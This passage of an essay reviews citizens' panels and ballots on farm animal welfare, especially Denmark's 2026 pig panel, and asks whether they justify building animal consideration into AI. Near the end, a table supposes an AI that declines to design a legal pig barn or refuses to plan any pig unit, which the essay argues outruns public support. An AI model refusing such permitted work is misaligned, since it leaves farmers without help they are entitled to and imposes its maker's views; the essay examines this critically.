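A 2025 study had a different result. Forty students who had chosen to take a course at the University of Washington finished it with more trust in farmers and more moderate positions. Only the study's abstract is public, so readers cannot check how the researchers measured either change, what the students read, or whom they met.

If most of the students arrived wanting an end to animal farming, "moderated" means that deliberation moved them down from Level 4, the opposite of what Singer's escalator predicts. If they began at both extremes, it may mean that both groups moved towards the middle. Some of this movement happens even without deliberation, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again. Trusting farmers is also different from approving of how they keep animals, as the dairy farm visits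 showed.

Even so, the study should make advocates cautious. The Riverside students moved towards animals after reading an article against eating meat and none in favour of it, while the Washington students seem to have moved towards farmers. Students' conclusions may well depend on whom the teacher invites.

### Denmark's panel on pigs, 2026

Denmark keeps about two pigs for every inhabitant and produced 31.8 million of them in 2025. According to the industry's association, pig exports that year were worth 36.9 billion kroner (nearly €5 billion), and pigs account for 33,300 jobs directly and indirectly. Denmark is therefore a good place to test whether deliberation can move people towards animals even when much is at stake.

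In 2024 a broad majority of the parliament made an animal welfare agreement called "Together for the Animals", which included a citizens' panel. The fullest account of the panel is *Fewer pigs, more space* by Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for citizens' assemblies and so has an interest in their success. In autumn 2025, 10,012 randomly chosen adults received an invitation, and 491 volunteered. The organisers drew 36 of the volunteers by lot to match the population in age, sex and region, and 31 took part regularly. Two organisations that specialise in public participation, We Do Democracy and Democracy X, ran the panel independently of the ministry. Members met for two full weekends and three online evenings, according to EPTA's *Citizen's panel on animal welfare*, an entry in a directory kept by a network of parliamentary technology advisers. The meetings took about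 32 hours in total between January and April 2026.

The official question was how to improve Denmark's pig industry, not whether it should continue. Members heard from scientists, farming experts, animal welfare organisations and pig farmers, and both the industry and campaigners made submissions. Members then wrote their own recommendations.

On 2 September they presented eight recommendations with 33 measures to the minister for nature and animal welfare, Christian Rabjerg Madsen, and to a parliamentary committee. "We cannot continue with the kind of pig farming we have in Denmark," they wrote. Among other things, they asked for:

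- at least 1.3 square metres indoors and 2.4 outdoors for every pig, which together is about the area of two single beds, at once in new barns and by 2040 in existing ones;
- an end to the confinement of sows, with more space and nesting material when they give birth;
- an end to routine tail docking, the practice of cutting off piglets' tails;
- more inspections and much heavier penalties, up to the loss of the right to keep animals;
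- an end to exports of live pigs, within five years according to Bønløkke (2026), in *Borgerpanel vil skære i griseproduktionen og stoppe eksporten inden fem år*.

Some of these would only enforce existing rules. Rigsrevisionen (2026), Denmark's national audit office, points out that routine tail docking has been illegal in the EU since 1993. Others are plainly Level 2. The panel goes further in its view that Denmark should raise fewer pigs, even if that means more expensive meat, lower production and perhaps lost markets. Members thought a 95 per cent cut in conventional farming would be appropriate if it otherwise carried on unchanged.

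A cut of that size to all 31.8 million pigs would leave about 1.6 million, or roughly one for every four inhabitants. The figure is more a threat than a target, and Agrodigital's *36 daneses al azar podrían decidir el futuro del sector porcino* (2026), a report in the Spanish farming press, also describes the drastic cut as what should happen if welfare does not improve.

The condition is evidence of members' reasons for wanting fewer pigs. Pig farming also pollutes water, and the panel wanted to reduce its environmental impact substantially, so a member could have asked for fewer pigs without considering the pigs themselves. In the formula B > w × S + C, a large C would have been enough. But C would remain even if every pig had a straw bed, so someone concerned only about pollution would have had no reason to drop the demand once the industry treated its animals better. The most natural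 reading is that the pigs' suffering, S, was the main reason, which makes this the clearest Level 3 result from any mini-public on farm animals.

This is not Level 4, because members wanted Denmark to keep producing pork but to higher standards. Someone who thinks pigs have a right not to be used would not ask for 2.4 square metres outdoors. The question members were asked presupposed a pork industry, which left little room for that view, but they still proposed shrinking the industry.

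It is less clear how much members were giving up themselves. Exports of 36.9 billion kroner come to about 6,000 kroner a year for each inhabitant, but the loss would fall mostly on farmers, slaughterhouse workers and the towns around them. By the industry's count, about one Danish resident in 180 has a job that depends on pigs, so about four in five panels of 36 chosen purely at random would include no one with such a job. For most members, B would affect the price of pork and their share in the country's prosperity, while a farmer would lose the farm. Members could also expect shops to import pork, in which case some of the suffering would move abroad.

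Exports of live animals are a different case. In the second quarter of 2025, Denmark exported 4.1 million live pigs, nearly all of them piglets, and slaughtered 3.3 million. Farmers in Germany and Poland fatten most of the exported piglets. Someone might oppose this trade out of concern for piglets on long lorry journeys, or because it sends slaughterhouse jobs to Poland.

The votes were almost unanimous, so they don't show which measures members cared about most and which they merely accepted. The 33 measures had 97 per cent approval on average, or about one vote against each measure if all 31 regular members voted. No member published a minority opinion, although they had the chance to. The results of the Swiss assembly on food policy had the same limitation.

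### What else was happening in Denmark

Members deliberated while much of the country was already moving in the same direction. In August 2025, before the invitations went out, the Danish Animal Ethics Council said it found it hard to see how conventional pig farming met the intentions of the animal welfare act. According to Retsinformation, the state's legal database, the act requires people to protect animals as well as possible from pain, suffering and anxiety, and to house them with regard to their behavioural needs. The council will now assess the panel's proposals, but its approval would add little because it has already come close to the panel's main conclusion.

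On 27 April, as the panel was finishing its work, Denmark's state auditors sharply criticised two ministries' inspections of pig farms. They said farmers could avoid inspections and tougher penalties, and that penalties were generally mild. A member who asked for stricter inspections that spring might have learned of these problems from the panel's experts or from the news.

Politicians also competed to promise animals better conditions during an election campaign. During that campaign, the polling company Epinion found that 53 per cent of Danes were willing to pay more for food produced with higher animal welfare, according to *Dansk valgkamp i landbrugets tegn*, a repost of Danish news coverage on Head Topics. The figure had been 55 per cent in December, so the campaign does not seem to have made the public more willing to pay. This is some reason to think that the panel's position was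 not due only to the campaign, though nobody seems to have asked the panel Epinion's question.

A trade association of food companies responded to the poll by arguing that people don't buy what they say they support, since only 2.7 per cent of pigs slaughtered in Denmark come from free-range or organic farms. Much of that pork is exported, so the figure also reflects what foreign shoppers buy. The Swiss vote of 2022 is more troubling, because support there collapsed while opponents campaigned on cost. The Danish panel gave farmers 14 years to make the transition, less than the Swiss proposal did, and reached 97 per cent support without facing an opposing campaign.

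### How politicians and farmers replied

The minister said that politicians have a duty to listen when citizens invest so much time. Lars Aagaard, who chairs the parliamentary committee, praised the panel but doubted that Denmark could end live exports altogether. He called some proposals "pretty radical and categorical" and said they lacked a cost assessment. Bjørn Bedsted of Democracy X had said that members considered the consequences of their proposals. Both may be right, because members could have accepted higher meat prices and lost markets in general without seeing an estimate of either.

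The farmers objected on other grounds. Jeppe Bloch Nielsen, chairman of the pig producers' association Danske Svineproducenter, argued that EU rules on the free movement of goods would not allow an export ban. He also complained that the panel had never been inside a pig barn (Wolfenberg, 2026, *Svineformand kritiserer borgerpanel*). His association had offered to host a visit at his own farm and pay all the costs.

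The complaint has some merit, because a panel that wants to change how farmers keep pigs ought to see how they do it. But a visit to a farm chosen and paid for by the producers would have shown members one side's best example. The dairy farm visits suggest it might not have reassured them anyway. A fairer plan would have sent them to two farms, one picked by the producers and one chosen at random from the ministry's inspection list.

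Since then the government has moved faster than the panel's timetable required. The minister wanted to halt the expansion of pig farms as soon as possible. The Jyllands-Posten podcast episode *Vil du have færre svin, Rabjerg?* describes the government's plans as among the most far-reaching changes ever to Danish pig farming. At the end of September the government announced four-party talks on the industry's future. On 5 October it named three experts to prepare the talks, including Lene Juul Pedersen, an animal welfare researcher who had also advised the panel.

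The experts are to describe how different measures would affect business, jobs and animals, which will supply the assessment Aagaard found lacking. The talks start in the new year and are due to finish within six months. Ministeriet for Natur og Dyrevelfærd's announcement, *Tre eksperter skal klæde grisefireparten på* (2026), does not mention the citizens' panel. The ministry has promised to tell panel members within six months what has become of their proposals and to review progress again after two years, but it does not have to adopt any of the proposals.

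### Recruitment arithmetic

The organisers invited 10,012 Danes, and 491 (4.9 per cent) volunteered. Nobody knows how the volunteers' feelings about animals differed from those of the other 9,521, but the effect of a plausible difference is easy to calculate.

Suppose a fraction s of the population cares strongly about animals, and that these people volunteer at k times the rate of everybody else. Their share of the volunteers is then

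s × k / (s × k + 1 − s)

If a fifth of people care strongly about animals (s = 0.2) and volunteer at three times the rate of others (k = 3), they make up 0.6 / 1.4, or 43 per cent, of volunteers. Among the 10,012 people invited, about 2,000 would care strongly and 210 of them would volunteer, along with about 280 of the other 8,000. A draw of 36 from that pool would contain about 15 people who care strongly, compared with seven in a true cross-section of Danes. Their share of the pool would be 33 per cent if they volunteered at twice the rate of others, and 56 per cent at five times the rate.

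A threefold difference is plausible. The invitation asked people to spend 32 hours, several of them at weekends, discussing animal welfare. The organisers have since recommended paying members of future national assemblies. Payment, which the New Haven poll and the New Zealand jury both offered, gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to come.

Balancing the panel by age, sex and region does little about this. Suppose the fifth who care strongly about animals are made up of 30 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men. With k still at 3, they would be 56 per cent of the women who volunteer and 25 per cent of the men. A panel with equal numbers of women and men would then have 41 per cent who care strongly, only slightly below the 43 per cent without the quota. Quotas can correct only for differences between the groups they balance, and most of the difference is between people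 in the same group, such as two forty-year-old women in Jutland.

The RSPCA also balanced its assembly members by their attitudes to animals. This helps if volunteers answer honestly and the organisers know how attitudes are spread in the population, but it can't correct for differences that the question misses. In the RSPCA's own survey, 71 per cent of British adults call themselves animal lovers. If the charity had used that question for its quota, a representative assembly of 44 would have had about 31 animal lovers. But the animal lovers who volunteer to spend 25 hours on animal welfare may be the ones who also think about hens, while those who don't volunteer may only mean that they have a dog.

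The panel's larger share of members who care strongly could explain only about one percentage point of the Danish result. If that 43 per cent voted for everything, the remaining members must have approved about 95 per cent of the time for the average to reach 97 per cent. Weighting the two groups by their true shares, 20 and 80 per cent, lowers the average to 96 per cent. Even if all five members who stopped attending regularly had come back and voted against every measure, average approval would still have been about 84 per cent.

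Overrepresentation of animal lovers cannot by itself produce near-unanimity, but it could still have a large indirect effect. With 15 enthusiasts instead of seven, every small group has two or three of them, and they will often be the best informed and the first to suggest wording. People who care less may go along with a text they would not have written. A more serious possibility is that the volunteers who did not care strongly about animals were also unlike the people they represented. A Dane who thinks pig farms are fine as they are may see no point in spending two weekends on them, and reweighting cannot add the views of people who never volunteered.

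The European Commission's open consultation had no lottery to limit self-selection. According to 3tres3, 99 per cent of the citizens who responded supported phasing out cages, compared with 93 per cent of the NGOs. A figure of 97 per cent from a panel drawn by lot deserves more weight, though not nearly as much more as the difference in method suggests, because only one in twenty of the Danes invited volunteered.

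### Interested sponsors

Those most willing to pay for a citizens' assembly usually want something from it. The RSPCA campaigns for animals and runs RSPCA Assured, a label for farms that meet its welfare standards. Its assembly recommended welfare labels and more support for higher-welfare farming. Members also wanted a campaign on responsible pet ownership and thought the RSPCA should "ideally take the lead". They could have reached these conclusions without any deliberate steering. Most people in Britain would name the RSPCA if asked which charity should run such a campaign, and spending hours as its guests can only have strengthened that view.

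The RSPCA's table of the assembly's recommendations has 16 entries, but according to a footnote, one of them, on using technology to monitor welfare, did not come from the members as a core recommendation. An independent publisher would not have included it. However, the RSPCA set out its own policies separately, and the members sometimes went further. They wanted to ban shooting for sport, while the charity asked for consultations on a legal framework to deal with its harms. They also wanted a dedicated regulator for pets, whereas the charity preferred to fund local enforcement and review licensing. If the RSPCA had steered the assembly closely, the members' recommendations would presumably have matched its own policies.

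The Danish state had interests on both sides, since it collects taxes from the pig industry and answers to voters who say they want better treatment for pigs. Its panel nonetheless produced the most demanding recommendations of the four forums. This is evidence against the simple theory that an assembly gives the answer its sponsor wants, as is the 2013 dialogue on animal research, which ended badly for the trade body that commissioned it. But there are too few cases, with different questions in each, to rule out sponsor influence.

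A sponsor probably has more influence over a panel's speakers and agenda than over its votes. The three academics who followed the Danish panel, Pedersen and the animal ethicists Peter Sandøe and Mickey Gjerris, judged that members had received balanced information. They were well placed to know, but they had also taken part in the process. The organisers recommended a broader range of information and more time to deliberate next time. To test what people think after a full hearing, a panel would need to hear a good case that pigs should not be farmed at all and a good case that Danish pig farms are already good enough. Neither the academics' judgement nor the organisers' recommendations show whether the Danish panel heard either case.

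### The four forums on the four levels

| Forum | Sponsor | Question or agenda | Outcome | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trondheim, 2023 | Research project | The best possible welfare in farming | Eight principles, including a limit on animal numbers | 1 and 2, with a possible step to 3 |
| RSPCA assembly, 2025 | Animal welfare charity | Ideas that did best in a national poll | 15 recommendations, each with at least 75% support | Mostly 2; 3 on cages and shooting |
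| University of Washington, 2025 | University | A course that students chose | More trust in farmers, more moderate positions | Unclear; possibly downward |
| Denmark, 2026 | State | How to improve pig farming | 33 measures, 97% average approval | 2 and 3 |

None of the forums reached Level 4, and none offered it to its members as a real option. The highest level each forum reached also depends on how much the proposal would burden the people who voted for it. Danish members accepted higher pork prices, which they would pay themselves, along with the loss of other people's jobs.

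These are final positions, which alone don't show whether deliberation changed members' views. Only the Washington study reports a change. In the others, members may well have wanted all of this when they arrived. Garner's caveats, that information caused the shifts, that values stayed the same and that partisans hardly moved, therefore remain untested in all four cases, even though these forums had the chance to ask about animals directly.

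None of them reported a control group either, though the Danish organisers could have formed one from the 455 volunteers left over after the draw. These volunteers had wanted to join the panel as much as the 36 who did, and mostly the lottery had kept them out. If the organisers had sent all 491 the same short questionnaire in December and again in May, they could have compared panel members with unsuccessful volunteers of the same age, sex and region. Both groups would have lived through the same election and read about the same auditors' report, so a difference that emerged between them would have come from the panel. With 36 members, the organisers could have detected only a large change, such as a move from wanting bigger pens to wanting a 95 per cent cut.

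Sending the same questionnaire to a few hundred of the 9,521 people who had not volunteered would have measured how much more often enthusiasts volunteer than other people, instead of leaving the threefold figure as a guess. Many would have ignored it, as they ignored the first letter, but a five-minute survey is a much smaller commitment than two weekends in a conference room.

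## Whether the findings justify building animal consideration into AI

Some of the people who want AI systems to take account of animals appeal to what the public would think after reflection. Their argument runs:

1. AI should follow people's idealized preferences, or what they would want on reflection.
2. On reflection, people would include animals in their moral views.
3. So AI should include animals.

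The conclusion follows only if "include animals" means the same thing throughout the argument. If reflection would lead people to want bigger pens, that supports an AI that favours bigger pens, but not one that refuses to help farmers.

The argument also uses what people want for animals as evidence of what they want from AI. A Californian who voted to get hens out of cages may not want her recipe app to bring up hen welfare. None of the juries, ballots or trials covered how an AI should treat questions about animals, so even the best of them supports building animal consideration into AI only indirectly.

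### From ideal observers to extrapolated volition

Philosophers developed the idea of idealized preferences long before anyone proposed building it into a machine. In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth analysed moral judgements as claims about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine them all vividly, has no personal stake or distorting passions, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. On this view, an act is right if the observer would approve of it.

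Impartiality, as Firth defines it, rules out only preferences that depend on a tie to particular individuals or groups, such as favoring humans because they are one's own species. An ideal observer could still hold that human beings matter more than pigs, whoever is judging, so having no personal stake doesn't require it to treat pigs and people alike.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which of a person's desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", the process of repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind. To test a desire for cheap eggs, she would picture the battery cage every time she reached for the carton. If she still wanted the eggs, the desire would count as rational. Peter Railton argued in "Facts and Values" (1986) that a person's good is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want.

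Brandt's and Railton's accounts start from what is good or rational for the person herself. Her informed self might want her not to dwell on hens, because dwelling on them would make her miserable and do the hens no good. These accounts need a further principle to imply anything about how she should treat hens.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into a proposal for what a superintelligent machine should do. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone trying to help Fred would consider what he would ask for if he knew. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to do the same for humanity. It would work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and act where those wishes agree.

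He measures an extrapolation partly by its distance from the person's present views. At short distance, she would agree with the extrapolated wish as soon as someone explained it. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

In the essay, Yudkowsky presents the treatment of animals as a possible moral blind spot. He wanted the extrapolation to reach far enough to find the ordinary practices that people will one day regard as crimes. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

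Nobody can carry out an extrapolation like this today. Yudkowsky meant it for a machine that could model human minds in detail. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account from a website he helped to create, calls it far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique, addresses people who assume that extrapolation would solve the problem of wild animal suffering. Its first objection is that the extrapolation will almost certainly never happen. So anyone who wants today's AI to follow idealized preferences has to estimate them, and the juries, courses and ballots are most of the available evidence.

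### Why the extrapolation starts from humans

Yudkowsky would have the machine extrapolate only the humans now living, who could then decide whether to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees". Arbital gives three reasons not to include all mammals from the start.

One argument against building in concern for mammals is that it could be a mistake, and one that would be hard to undo. Arbital argues that if people ought to care about mammals, nearly everyone would see this after enough thought, and the extrapolation would then protect them. If extrapolated humanity did not care, it argues, including mammals was not right in the first place. This argument protects animals only if reflection leads people to care about them, which is the point in dispute. It also makes rightness depend on human reflection. A philosopher who thinks that a pig's suffering matters whatever people come to believe would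 reject that.

Another reply is that the extrapolated wishes of animals might be appalling. Animals might outvote humans and choose to rule as "God-Emperors" over other suffering animals. This is a fair reason not to give pigs a vote, but pigs can have moral standing without one. A designer could require that the outcome not be terrible for pigs without asking what pigs would want.

The remaining reply concerns fairness among people who might otherwise fight over the machine. Mammals do not sponsor the project and will not get angry if it leaves them out, but people who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them. Arbital relies most on this reply because the other two would equally justify leaving out every human except the machine's builders.

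Young children and uncontacted tribes do not sponsor it either, yet Arbital includes them. It argues that ignoring powerless living people would be unkind, that they will be present in the future the machine shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that including everyone alive keeps the boundary simple. Pigs are also powerless and alive, and may be present in that future, so the first two reasons carry over to them. The last two do not. They help people agree with one another but have nothing to do with what anyone owes a pig. Under this proposal, then, what happens to animals depends almost entirely on what humans would come to want.

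### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence that people would include animals is strong at Level 1, and little of it depends on deliberation. The residents of Trondheim wanted farmers to see welfare from the animal's perspective, and members of the Scottish forums brought up the subject of animals without prompting. An AI that gave animals no weight would disagree with nearly everyone, whether or not they had reflected on the question.

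At Level 2, several kinds of study with different weaknesses agree. Jurors may have been fonder of animals than the average citizen, but voters in California and Massachusetts had not volunteered to deliberate about animal welfare. Those voters may have been worried about salmonella, but the Trondheim and Danish panels gave reasons that concerned the animals. Readers of online material about sow housing turned against stalls without taking part in a jury. A single bias is unlikely to explain all of these results. It is unclear how much reflection contributed, since support for the first Californian measure barely moved during the campaign.

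The evidence on whether reflection leads people to Level 3 is mixed. The Danish panel and the Riverside classes on Rachels's article count in favour, while the Swiss vote, the defeats in Denver and Sonoma, and the unchanged moral views of the *Good For Us* viewers count against. It seems reasonable to say that some people reach Level 3 after reflection, but nobody has shown that most would.

No mini-public recommended Level 4, and none heard the case for it at any length. Philosophers are divided even over the weaker claim that eating animals is wrong. This evidence gives an AI developer no grounds for assuming that ideally reflective people would accept equal consideration, though it doesn't show that they would reject it.

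Yudkowsky's proposal also counts every living person. Nearly all the studies about animals took place in Europe and North America, where about one in seven people live. People elsewhere may start with quite different views on pigs, cattle and dogs.

### What people meet first

If one copy of a woman grew up beside a well-run free-range farm and another copy spent her first working summer in a slaughterhouse, the two might still disagree after learning every fact about farming. This is because what each already felt about farms would affect how she took in everything she learned afterwards.

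Several philosophers have raised versions of this problem for theories of full information. David Velleman argued in 1988, against Brandt, that there is no single correct way to present a fact vividly, and that a picture, a story and a table of figures can move the same person differently. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that one person could take in everything relevant to her life and still judge from a single point of view, since some experiences change the person doing the judging. Joe Carlsmith concluded more broadly in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that a person has many possible idealized versions, that these may disagree, and that no further fact about her determines which one has authority.

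*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to be the next chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. It is hard to say what the hunter-gatherer would want if he had the scientist's knowledge but remained himself.

The same difficulty arose on a small scale in the 2013 dialogue on animal research, where opinion shifted one way after the briefing and the other way after the campaigners' film.

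A defender can reply that only conclusions reached by every reasonable route should count. For example, five pieces of evidence can come in 120 orders. If a person ended at Level 2 or higher in all of them, and at Level 4 in only a few, her reflection would support Level 2 and leave Level 4 open. LessWrong's *Coherent extrapolated volition* quotes a similar remark by Yudkowsky, that an AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolation and keep other options open.

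The reply works if people can agree on which routes are reasonable. Growing up in a family that makes its living from caged hens is ordinary, and adding that route to the list might leave the routes with less in common. As Carlsmith points out, whoever draws up the list makes part of the decision. Modest conclusions are still less vulnerable to this problem than ambitious ones, because few routes seem likely to lead someone to think that a pig's pain does not matter at all.

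### A preference for humans that survives reflection

Singer assumes in his escalator argument that careful reasoning weakens people's preference for their own species. The philosopher Bernard Williams disagreed in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who impartially conclude that the universe would be better if they took charge of humans or got rid of them. If some humans agreed and joined the aliens, Williams thought the others could fairly ask them, "Which side are you on?" In his view, loyalty to humanity is part of the outlook from which people reason, and reflection need not expose it as an error.

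Critics answer that a racist could make the same appeal to loyalty. Williams thought the cases differ because racists usually fall back on false claims about the people they despise, whereas care for other human beings does not depend on such claims. Someone who finds this unconvincing will think Williams has described a bias and declined to correct it. Thoughtful people hold both positions, so a developer cannot assume that reflection removes the preference for humans.

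Shelly Kagan argues for a ranking on different grounds in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He holds that moral status comes in degrees and depends on mental capacities, so a person's interests count for more than a pig's similar interests, and a pig's for more than a fly's. This contradicts Level 4, but Kagan also thinks people treat animals abominably.

A rough calculation shows how he can hold both views. Suppose an hour of a pig's misery counts a tenth as much as an hour of similar human misery, and a pig is miserable for all of its 180 days in a barn. Those 4,320 hours would count the same as 432 hours, or 18 days, of human misery. The benefit of cheaper pork would have to be at least that large to justify the barn. If the pig is miserable only a tenth of the time, the figure falls to less than two days, so the facts about how pigs fare matter as much as the ranking.

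Williams did not defend cruelty either. He thought concern for animals' suffering was part of a decent human outlook. Both objections therefore weaken the case for an AI that treats like interests equally, but they do not weaken the case for Levels 1 and 2, and Kagan's view is compatible with much of Level 3.

### If agreement never comes

People may still disagree after careful reflection. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that nobody should count on most people arriving at the correct moral view and acting on it, even in a future with advanced AI. They place more hope in bargains between people with different values, though they warn that threats could undermine these bargains. On a small scale, the New Zealand jurors also split after hearing the same seven witnesses.

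Yudkowsky allowed for this. He listed "humanity didn't want anything coherent" as a possible result, and he said that programmers must not force the wishes to agree. But on his account agreement depends on how strongly people hold a wish as well as how many hold it, so a weak and confused preference in 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one in 10 per cent. He also suggested that the machine should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though he doubted that such rules belonged in the machine's starting design.

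Arbital argues that a small minority with strong views should be enough to protect animals, since most people would gain little from hurting them in a world with superintelligent machines. For example, suppose views are weighted by strength, and 90 out of 100 people mildly prefer the cheapest pork, with a strength of 1 each. If the other 10 want an end to close confinement, with a strength of 12 each, the minority outweighs the majority by 120 to 90.

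Today, however, some people would lose a great deal. If two of the 90 are pig farmers whose livelihoods are at stake, and each has a preference of strength 20, the total against the minority becomes 88 + 40, or 128, and the minority loses. Arbital's argument is about a future in which machines can supply anything the farmers and their customers need, so it has little bearing on a ban on confinement next year.

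Giving weight to minorities with strong preferences might let a few devoted vegans protect pigs, but it also has a danger that Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note added to the page in 2023. Under one bargaining rule, in which everyone starts with an equal chance of becoming dictator, a small group that truly wanted others to suffer could demand nearly everything in return for not doing harm.

Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that people need only find outcomes they can all accept, and that whether they can depends on resources. Two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples. Similarly, good pork grown without pigs might satisfy both someone who loves bacon and someone who hates pig farms. It would not satisfy a person who wants nobody anywhere to keep pigs, or one who values pig farming as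 a way of life, because these people care about more than what they get for themselves.

### A panel is not an ideal reflector

The Danish panel met for 32 hours, far short of the full information and ample time that idealization assumes. On Yudkowsky's scale, a citizens' panel covers short distances and perhaps the beginning of the medium ones, and a university course goes a little further. The remaining distance to full information is unknown, and so is the direction opinion would take. A person might give animals more weight in the first week and partly reverse that after a year.

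Short hearings are a weak proxy for longer deliberation, but they still provide some evidence. If 30 hours of hearings move people in the same direction in many countries, under sponsors with different aims, that is a reason to expect 300 hours to move them further that way, unless there is some reason to think the early movement was unusual. But most forums on animals recorded only members' final views, so their results don't show a change that could be projected forward.

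Yudkowsky himself warned against extrapolating far on someone else's behalf. He wrote that in everyday life, a helpful person should not extrapolate beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at this and fond of meddling. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He meant this rule for humans, who are not superintelligent. A present-day chatbot is much closer to the human case than to a superintelligence, because it cannot read the friend's mind and its maker has opinions of its own.

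An AI that talks to many people can also change the opinions it is supposed to follow. In experiments, chatbots have shifted what people say about meat. If a widely used assistant favoured animals in its answers, and surveys then found more concern for animals, the surveys would no longer be independent evidence of what people think on reflection.

### Grounds that need no idealization

A developer could build an AI to respect people's present opinions about animals, without a theory of what they would think after ideal reflection. Voters have approved roomier housing for hens, pigs and calves, and most Danes told pollsters that they would pay more for better animal welfare.

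However, present opinion has familiar faults, such as favouring animals that people keep as pets. In *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI*, Ghose, Tse and colleagues, including Peter Singer (2024), tested how GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered 24 types of question about 17 animals from eight points of view, which gave 3,264 answers per model. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how far it considered the animal's own perspective.

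In one set of averages, answers written from the standpoint of public opinion scored 92 for dogs, 57 for chickens, 45 for pigs and 23 for shrimp. An AI model scored the answers, which were also written by AI, and Ghose and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept. But the ranking is believable as a picture of public opinion, and it would be odd to defend it by claiming that dogs suffer twice as much as pigs.

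Another approach is to look for principles that people can accept for different reasons. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020) that the aim should be fair principles that people with different moral views can endorse, and that this doesn't require finding the true moral theory first. "Do not make animals suffer for nothing" is a good candidate because a Christian who believes in stewardship, a farmer who takes pride in his stock and a utilitarian can all accept it.

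Gabriel also considered asking what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and combining people's views by vote. Neither method determines whether animals should be among the parties. People choosing principles have no selfish reason to protect pigs if they know they are human, but a very strong one if they might turn out to be pigs. The philosopher Mark Rowlands has argued that they should not know their species, but this assumption already grants animals much of the moral standing that the method was supposed to test.

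Developers could also argue directly for considering animals. Ghose and colleagues reason that some animals can feel pain and pleasure, that this is enough for their interests to matter, and that people who build a technology should therefore consider its effects on those animals. Surveys cannot refute this argument because it does not depend on what people believe. But it establishes only Level 1. Developers would need further arguments about how much animals' interests weigh to justify an AI that recommends closing a farm.

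The direct argument raises the question of who has the right to act on it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to hold them to their own higher aims, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those aims. An assistant that steered every user towards vegetarianism because its maker found Singer convincing would be a clear case of imposition.

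Yet the worry about paternalism mostly concerns decisions about a person's own life. A farmer who packs pigs tightly affects the pigs, and few people think an adviser must ignore harm to others because the client did not ask about it. People disagree about whether harm to pigs counts as harm to others, and how much weight it should get.

### What the developers' published rules say

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It includes "welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among fourteen values that Claude may have to weigh when a request could cause harm. The others, listed in no particular order, include education, privacy, the rule of law, people's autonomy and the benefits of innovation. The document also treats harm to "non-human beings" as a reason against an action. The January 2026 version contained the same lines.

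This is an explicit commitment to Level 1. By itself it goes no further, because the document does not say how much weight each consideration should get. None of the hard constraints, the few things Claude must never do whatever the argument, concerns animal welfare. Anthropic also tells Claude not to moralise when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, and by default not to give personal opinions on contested political topics such as abortion. Whether factory farming is such a topic is a matter of judgement. The document describes intentions, and Anthropic acknowledges that a model's behaviour may not match them.

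The passage on animals includes them in the list without claiming that the public would endorse doing so after reflection. This is closer to a direct moral judgement, and one that most people already share.

OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec. The 2025 editions described the company's purpose as benefiting humanity, told models to take an objective point of view by default and discouraged unrequested moralising. They did not appear to name animal welfare as a value to weigh in its own right. OpenAI revises the document often, so later editions may differ.

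Developers have sometimes asked the public what rules an AI should follow, but none of the best-known exercises seems to have asked participants to deliberate about animals. The studies that did ask people about animals did not cover AI. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and to propose their own. Participants could have proposed a rule about animals, but they voted on short statements online and did not hear witnesses or discuss a brief. OpenAI funded a set of experiments in democratic input the same year. The large online deliberative polls that Goyal and colleagues studied dealt with the metaverse and generative AI.

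### An AI asked to plan a pig unit

Suppose a Danish farmer asks an AI to plan the cheapest legal barn for 1,000 pigs that will be fattened to about 105 kilos. EU rules require at least 0.65 square metres of floor for each pig of that weight, or 650 square metres in total. The citizens' panel's standard would require 1,300 square metres indoors and 2,400 outdoors.

| Level | What the AI would do | Support from the evidence |
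|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw up the plan. Where two layouts cost the same, choose the one that is better for the pigs. | Strong |
| 2 | Also price a roomier version with straw and undocked tails, and show it beside the legal minimum. | Fairly good |
| 3 | Recommend fewer pigs or the roomier barn even at a real loss to the farmer, and perhaps decline to design the minimum. | Mixed |
| 4 | Decline to plan any pig unit, or treat the pigs' interests as equal to the farmer's. | None |

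The behaviour at Level 1 would cost the farmer nothing, and he would probably approve of it. At Level 2, the AI gives him information and leaves the decision to him. This would also be good commercial advice. The panel wanted its space standard to apply to new barns at once, and the government is planning changes of its own, which a farmer would want to know before borrowing money for a building that may last for decades.

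In the ballots and panels, people backed rules that bind every farmer in the market, so an AI that insisted on the roomier barn would go beyond what they supported. If an AI held only its own users to the higher standard, they would pay for the extra space while their competitors did not, some might switch to another AI, and the pigs would gain little.

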